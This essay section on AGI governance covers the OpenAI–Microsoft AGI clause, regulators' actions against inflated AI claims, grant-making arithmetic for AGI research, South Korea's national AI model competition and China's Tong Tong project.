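### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contracts

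OpenAI and Microsoft had a more immediate reason to define AGI, because large sums depended on the definition. Under their original agreement, OpenAI's board could in principle have ended Microsoft's access to new technology by announcing that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

The profit figure of about $100 billion came from a private 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information reported in December 2024. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. The test protected Microsoft because OpenAI was losing money and could not plausibly meet it for years. It was also less exact than it looked, because the systems only had to be capable of earning the money, so somebody would still have had to forecast their profits.

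The companies revised the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Once the panel verified it, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whatever the panel found, though it would lose some rights to confidential research methods. The announcement did not name the experts or define AGI for them. OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so both would have had strong reasons to fight over who sat on the panel.

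The companies never used the panel. In April 2026 they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a total limit, regardless of its technological progress. The companies settled on a date after trying a board, a profit figure and an expert panel, even though they had excellent lawyers, direct access to the models and a great deal of money at stake.

### Who should certify

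*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking who wrote any definition of AGI that has public consequences, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, who can check the certificate and who may change the definition later. The paper compares a definition written by an AI company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be technically sound, but outsiders have reason to suspect it.

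OpenAI's board fails this test. The 2025 expert panel was better but still private. It would have answered a question about payments between two companies, so a legislature would have been unwise to use its verdict for another purpose.

Licensed private assessors, as in the Frontier Act, can offer skills that a ministry cannot afford to hire. Their independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies collected fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. America's aviation regulator let Boeing staff do part of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A government that relies on private assessors should therefore assign them to developers itself and collect the fees centrally.

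Government agencies have interests too. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it could use early access to a model that is good at hacking for more than safety. Under the executive order, its director decides which models are covered by a classified standard, and a company or citizen who doubts the decision has little to examine. Another U.S. Senate bill, S. 2604, would give questions about AGI to a Pentagon steering committee that includes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the deputy heads of the armed services. The committee could plan for the military effects of AGI, but it would need someone else to tell it whether a given system was AGI.

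The European arrangement divides the power more sensibly. Legislators wrote the criteria, independent scientists can raise an alarm about a model, the Commission decides, and the developer can ask for a reassessment or go to court. A specific person or body is responsible for each decision, and another can overrule it. The arrangement is slow, and the Commission still depends heavily on information from the companies. But the same division would suit a capability test. The institutes could report, for example, that a model breaks into 40 percent of test networks, and a minister would decide whether that is too many, since the acceptable level of danger is a political question.

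### Penalties for false claims

Regulators can also act against exaggerated AI projects without having to define intelligence, using laws much older than the AI industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) punishes companies that mislead investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punishes those that deceive customers.

In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. Nate promised to use AI to complete purchases from any online shop with one tap. According to the charges, Saniger raised more than $42 million by telling investors that the app needed human help only in rare cases, while the automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. Investigators could settle the matter from payroll records and internal messages, without testing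 how intelligent the software was.

The FTC's case against DoNotPay involved something closer to a claim of human-level ability. The company advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers that it could replace a human lawyer's expertise. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its documents were as good as a lawyer's and had employed no lawyers to check them. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, under an order that became final in February 2025. The FTC did not have to prove that the software was worse than a lawyer, because American law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

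In both cases, regulators checked whether specific statements were honest. They asked whether people were secretly doing the work and whether a company had done the tests its advertising implied. A company with a very narrow product could pass any such inquiry by describing the product truthfully. If Nate's software had filled in 97 percent of the orders, Saniger's claim would have been true even though the app could only shop.

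The law is also much weaker against vague claims. American courts generally treat boasts that nobody could verify as puffery, which is legal. Records can disprove a claim like "Our system automates 97 percent of purchases", but they probably can't disprove "AGI-capable" or "the AGI era". Companies therefore run less legal risk if they leave AGI undefined. A legislature could change this by requiring any company that advertises AGI to define the term and publish the results it relies on. The FTC already expects scientific evidence from companies that advertise health benefits.

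## How can a funder back promising projects without a test for AGI?

A public funder that backs a bad project usually loses only the grant, and one great success can make up for dozens of failures, whereas a regulator that overlooks a dangerous project may get no chance to correct the mistake. The funder can also divide its money among many projects, so it doesn't have to be right about any particular one. But it has to judge whether an approach is promising before there are any results, while a regulator can often wait until a developer plans a large training run or has a model to test.

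### The arithmetic of a grant

Let *p* be the probability that a grant leads to success, *B* the value of success and *C* the cost of the grant. A funder who makes the grant comes out ahead by *B* − *C* with probability *p*, and otherwise loses *C*. The expected gain is

*p*(*B* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*C* = *pB* − *C*

so the grant is worth making when *pB* is greater than *C*. A funder who cannot afford every such grant should start with those that have the highest *pB*/*C*. Only success that the grant causes should count. If a project has a 5 percent chance with private money alone and a 7 percent chance with the grant as well, *p* is 2 percent.

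Suppose a team asks for $10 million to build a system that learns office jobs from manuals. Success would be worth $400 million to the public, and the funder puts the chance at 2 percent. The expected benefit is $8 million, so the funder should refuse. At 3 percent it would be $12 million and the funder should pay, but nobody can tell a 2 percent chance from a 3 percent chance by reading a proposal.

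The funder could instead offer the team $500,000 for a six-month trial, to find out whether the system learns its third job faster than its second. Suppose 80 percent of the projects that would eventually succeed pass such a trial, along with 10 percent of those that would fail. The chance of passing is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.114, and the chance that a project that passes will succeed is

0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

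If the team passes the trial, the full grant has an expected benefit of $56 million. If the team fails, its chance of success drops below half a percent and the funder stops. Averaged over both outcomes, the trial is worth 0.016 × 400 − 0.114 × 10 − 0.5, or about $4.8 million, for a project that the funder would otherwise have turned down.

Better proposal reviewers would help less. Suppose an excellent panel recommends 60 percent of the proposals that would succeed and 30 percent of those that would fail. A recommended project then has a 4 percent chance of success, and the panel is worth about $1.7 million per proposal before paying its members.

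Across 100 such applicants, the funder would spend about $164 million on trials and full grants and could expect benefits of $640 million. Giving everyone the full grant immediately would cost $1 billion, for expected benefits of $800 million. Even if the projects succeed or fail independently, the programme with trials would have a one-in-five chance of producing no successes. If all 100 projects depend on the same wrong idea, they will all fail, so the funder should spread the money over different approaches as well as different teams.

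The trial also has to detect promise early. Neural networks in the 1970s would have done badly in any six-month trial. If 20 percent of the good projects pass instead of 80 percent, the trial's value falls from $4.8 million to $80,000. A funder who expects good ideas to mature slowly should run longer trials or keep funding a few teams that fail.

### Harmful successes and enormous promises

The rule assumes that success is good. Suppose the $400 million system also has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so success would do more harm than good on average, and a higher probability of success would make the grant worse. The public could lose far more than the funder, whose loss is limited to the grant. A funder of AGI research therefore has to subtract the expected harm from *B*, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that harm for the most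 capable systems.

The rule also favours applicants who promise the most, which encourages them to exaggerate. A company that says AGI will be worth $10 trillion needs only a one-in-a-million chance of success to justify a $10 million grant, and no reviewer can tell one in a million from one in a billion. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies a bet on God. A funder can protect itself by capping *B* or by counting only the benefits that the next stage of work could deliver.

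### Two plans for public money

McGinnis wanted his expert panels to support only projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards, to reduce the danger that a project would succeed and cause harm. The programme would start small and inexpensive, and the government would expand it once it had been shown to advance friendly AI. He preferred this to a prize partly because research indicated that prizes suit a goal that is difficult but feasible and easy to measure, with an impartial authority that pays out predictably. Friendly AI did not meet those conditions.

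Starting small makes sense for the same reason the paid trial does. But McGinnis's plan assumes that reviewers can recognise an adequate safeguard in a proposal, and that somebody can later measure whether the programme has brought friendly AI closer. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without a clear definition of friendly AI.

In 2009, shortly before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg proposed "a kind of AGI VC company", as quoted in the LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*. This parent organisation would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and replace them with teams that had new ideas. It would work on general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. Legg was responding to what he took to be the view of the institute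 now called MIRI, that only a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could be safe. He thought that relying on a single effort would almost certainly fail.

Legg's plan requires less foresight from the funder than McGinnis's, because the funder judges work that a team has already done. It still assumes that a sound approach will show progress before the funder loses patience. A public funder of early AGI research also lacks the evidence a venture capitalist gets from customers and later investors, whose spending shows whether a company is doing well. The safety half of the plan depends on noticing serious progress toward AGI in time, which Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could do.

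### South Korea's elimination rounds

South Korea has tried something close to Legg's scheme. In June 2025 its science ministry launched a competition to build a national AI model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading models, according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). Two months later it chose five groups of companies to share 200 billion won (about $150 million) of support, as The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) reports. The ministry planned to examine them every six months until only two remained in 2027. Renting 1,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, for one team for a six-month stage cost 31 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

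In the January 2026 round, benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts for 35 and a group of 49 users, including heads of AI start-ups, for 25. The experts read each team's technical report and training logs, Digital Today reports. To meet a condition of independence, the teams also had to start from untrained parameters and do all the training themselves, though they could use open-source designs.

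The condition caused a dispute over one company's honesty before the round began. On 1 January the head of another AI company claimed that Upstage, one of the five, had derived its model from a Chinese one, because some of the two models' numbers were 96.8 percent similar. Upstage held a live-streamed public meeting the next day and disclosed its complete training record. Its chief executive explained that numbers of this kind look alike in almost any two language models. The training record settled the dispute, and the accuser apologised on 3 January, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

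In Naver Cloud's case, by contrast, the facts were clear and the dispute was about the rule. Its model used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen, including the trained parameters. Naver's total score was among the top four, but the ministry eliminated it along with the lowest scorer, NC AI. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argues in Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* that a country needs the right and the ability to modify and run a model, whether or not its engineers trained every part. The ministry's rule makes sense for a government worried about depending on China, but it tests where a model came from, so it is of little use to a funder who wants to know how general a system is or how much progress its method will allow.

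The ministry had planned to eliminate only one team, so it opened a new contest for the empty place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, which had lost in 2025, declined to enter. An industry insider told Korea JoongAng Daily that many companies saw little to gain for the risk (*Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). Motif Technologies, a start-up, took the place.

In August the ministry eliminated Motif, although its model had the highest score of the four on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) reports that Motif objected. The ministry then published all the scores. The table combines the index scores with the ministry's points, as given in 최, 안 and 서's *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (2026).

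| Team | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The index was worth 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and the ministry gave each team about a quarter of its index score, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to 4 points. No model scored close to 100 on the index, so no team could have earned most of those 25 points. If the ministry had given the best team all 25 and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished with about 78.9 points and LG would have been eliminated with about 77.7.

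The ministry's formula was legitimate, and the ministry said the teams had raised no objection to the criteria beforehand. Motif also did much worse than the others with users, which is a good reason to doubt a model meant for wide use. But Motif asked whether the users had known whose model they were trying. LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea, so a test that was not blind would have favoured them. The ranking was also unstable. A funder who had given everything to LG, the winner in January, would have had the third-best team by August.

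The eliminated companies' share prices fell, and companies complained that the contest had branded capable developers as failures, according to 조 and 민's *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까* (2026). Unlike a private investor, a government can't drop a company quietly, because it has to announce and explain its decisions. If strong companies stay away as a result, the funder will have weaker candidates to choose from with every round.

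Meanwhile, leading models had improved. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of them, scored 61 on the same index, so even Motif's 47 was only 77 percent of its score. In October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that the competition would continue, but would aim to approach the open models used around the world. The government plans a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme for more advanced models from March 2027, as Lee explains in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Of this, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, whereas the original plan was to give each of the two finalists 1,000 chips. In 조's *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (2026), the ministry responds to the charge of inconsistency by asking which expert could have predicted a year like this one.

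The original 200 billion won is about 4 percent of the new sum, close to the share that the hypothetical trial cost. But the competition was a poor trial for the larger decision. Its published categories rewarded current performance, independence and usefulness, and none specifically covered how much a team's model would improve with ten times the computing power. All five original teams were also building large language models, so there was hardly any variety in the approaches the ministry funded.

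Teams have also had time to prepare for the final round. In November LG released a new version of its model to the public and reported that its combined performance on 24 measures had risen by more than 70 percent in eight weeks. According to 이's *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (2026), LG did the measuring itself, published no results on Korean benchmarks and cut the number of supported languages from ten to two. The model's score on AutomationBench rose from 16.9 to 74.6. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent on a test of the same name in September. If the figures are comparable, LG's model is far ahead of OpenAI's at office automation, but a funder should not accept that until someone other than LG has run the test.

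### Tong Tong

The Chinese government has supported a very different approach at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu. The institute's best-known system, Tong Tong, appears on a screen as a little girl in a simulated home. The institute presented Tong Tong in January 2024 and compared its abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old. Its program uses built-in values, such as a preference for tidiness, to choose tasks. For example, it might find a cloth and wipe up spilled milk without being instructed to.

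In his talk *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu says that most AI research uses large amounts of data for small tasks, and that he wants systems that can do large tasks with little data. In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he says a general AI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and make decisions based on its own values.

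The institute also developed a test for such systems. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposes placing an AI in a virtual world where it deals with objects and people, and grading its abilities and values on five levels. Software can generate endless new tasks, so a developer can't prepare an answer to each one, as it could with a fixed list of questions. But the tasks may differ only in small details, such as where the cups are in a kitchen, and a developer who has the generator can train on as many of them as it likes.

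The larger problem is that Tong Tong's makers also wrote the test. Their idea of intelligence determined both how they built the system and which abilities they test. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, uses the name "Tong Agent" for any agent that reaches human level. The group may be sincere, but a good result for Tong Tong on the Tong test would give a ministry only weak evidence. Ben Goertzel, quoted in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, thinks such tests are useful as long as nobody treats them as definitive measures.

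Outsiders can now partly check what a project's AI can do. *TongSIM* (2025) describes an open-source platform with 115 indoor scenes and some large outdoor ones, where agents must navigate, cooperate with others and do housework. Agents built on language models or trained by trial and error did well at some tasks but were poor at long-term planning, difficult spatial reasoning and social norms. A funder could have an independent laboratory design new scenes on this platform and test Tong Tong and its rivals in them under the same conditions.

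Reliable figures for the institute's budget are hard to find, so outsiders cannot easily apply the funding rule to it. Tong Tong has not become one of the leading AI systems, though two or three years is a short time to judge an unusual approach. It is still a reasonable bet as a modest part of China's AI spending, because other Chinese developers are already working on large language models. If language models reach a limit, all of Korea's finalists will reach it together, but Zhu's method might not.

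### What else a funder can buy

A funder can begin by asking for short expressions of interest, which is cheaper than running a trial. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to produce AI for managing systems such as power grids, with numerical guarantees about how it will behave. ARIA's *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) invited very short expressions of interest before one part of the programme opened to applications, including from individuals who might join a founding team. This takes applicants little work, and the funder learns who is available, though hardly anything about whether their ideas work. ARIA's goal is also more specific than McGinnis's "friendly AI", so reviewers can check a guarantee about a particular system even if they disagree about what makes an AI safe in general.

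A prize leaves the forecasting to the applicants, who know their own methods best. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build software that finds and repairs security flaws without human help. Seven finalists received $2 million each after a semifinal, and the winner received another $4 million. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The goal was difficult, feasible and easy to measure, as McGinnis's sources recommend, but it was also narrow. A prize for AGI would need an agreed test for AGI, and teams without rich backers would have no income until someone won the prize.

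In independent replication, the funder pays a second laboratory to rebuild the system from the first team's instructions. This will expose a hidden operator or a lucky run, and if the second laboratory succeeds, other teams can probably build on the method. Repeating a large training run can cost as much as the original, so the funder would normally ask for a smaller version.

| Tool | What it is good for | How an applicant can game it |
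|---|---|---|
| Staged grants | Promise, if each stage measures improvement | Propose easy milestones, or hold back finished results for the next stage |
| Prizes | Honesty, and one well-defined ability | Build a machine that can only win the prize |
| Hidden tests | Honesty, and generality across the tasks included | Train on imitations of the test |
| Independent replication | Honesty, and some evidence of promise | Hand over the finished model and leave out how to make it |
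| Access to computing | Promise, from the way results improve with scale | Copy a stronger model's answers, or report only the measures that improve |

Funders should make more use of access to computing as a form of support, because governments are already buying the chips. A funder could give every team the same modest allowance and ask it to train its system at three sizes, each ten times as large as the one before. The funder would set the tests itself and include many different kinds of task, since a narrow system such as a speech recogniser can also improve smoothly with scale. Suppose one team's success rate goes from 30 to 32 to 33 percent and another's from 5 to 12 to 26. The second team has the better claim to more chips, even though its system still scores lower, because it improves much faster with scale. The training would take place on the funder's own machines, so its staff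 could keep the logs and check whether the second team had trained its system on another model's answers.
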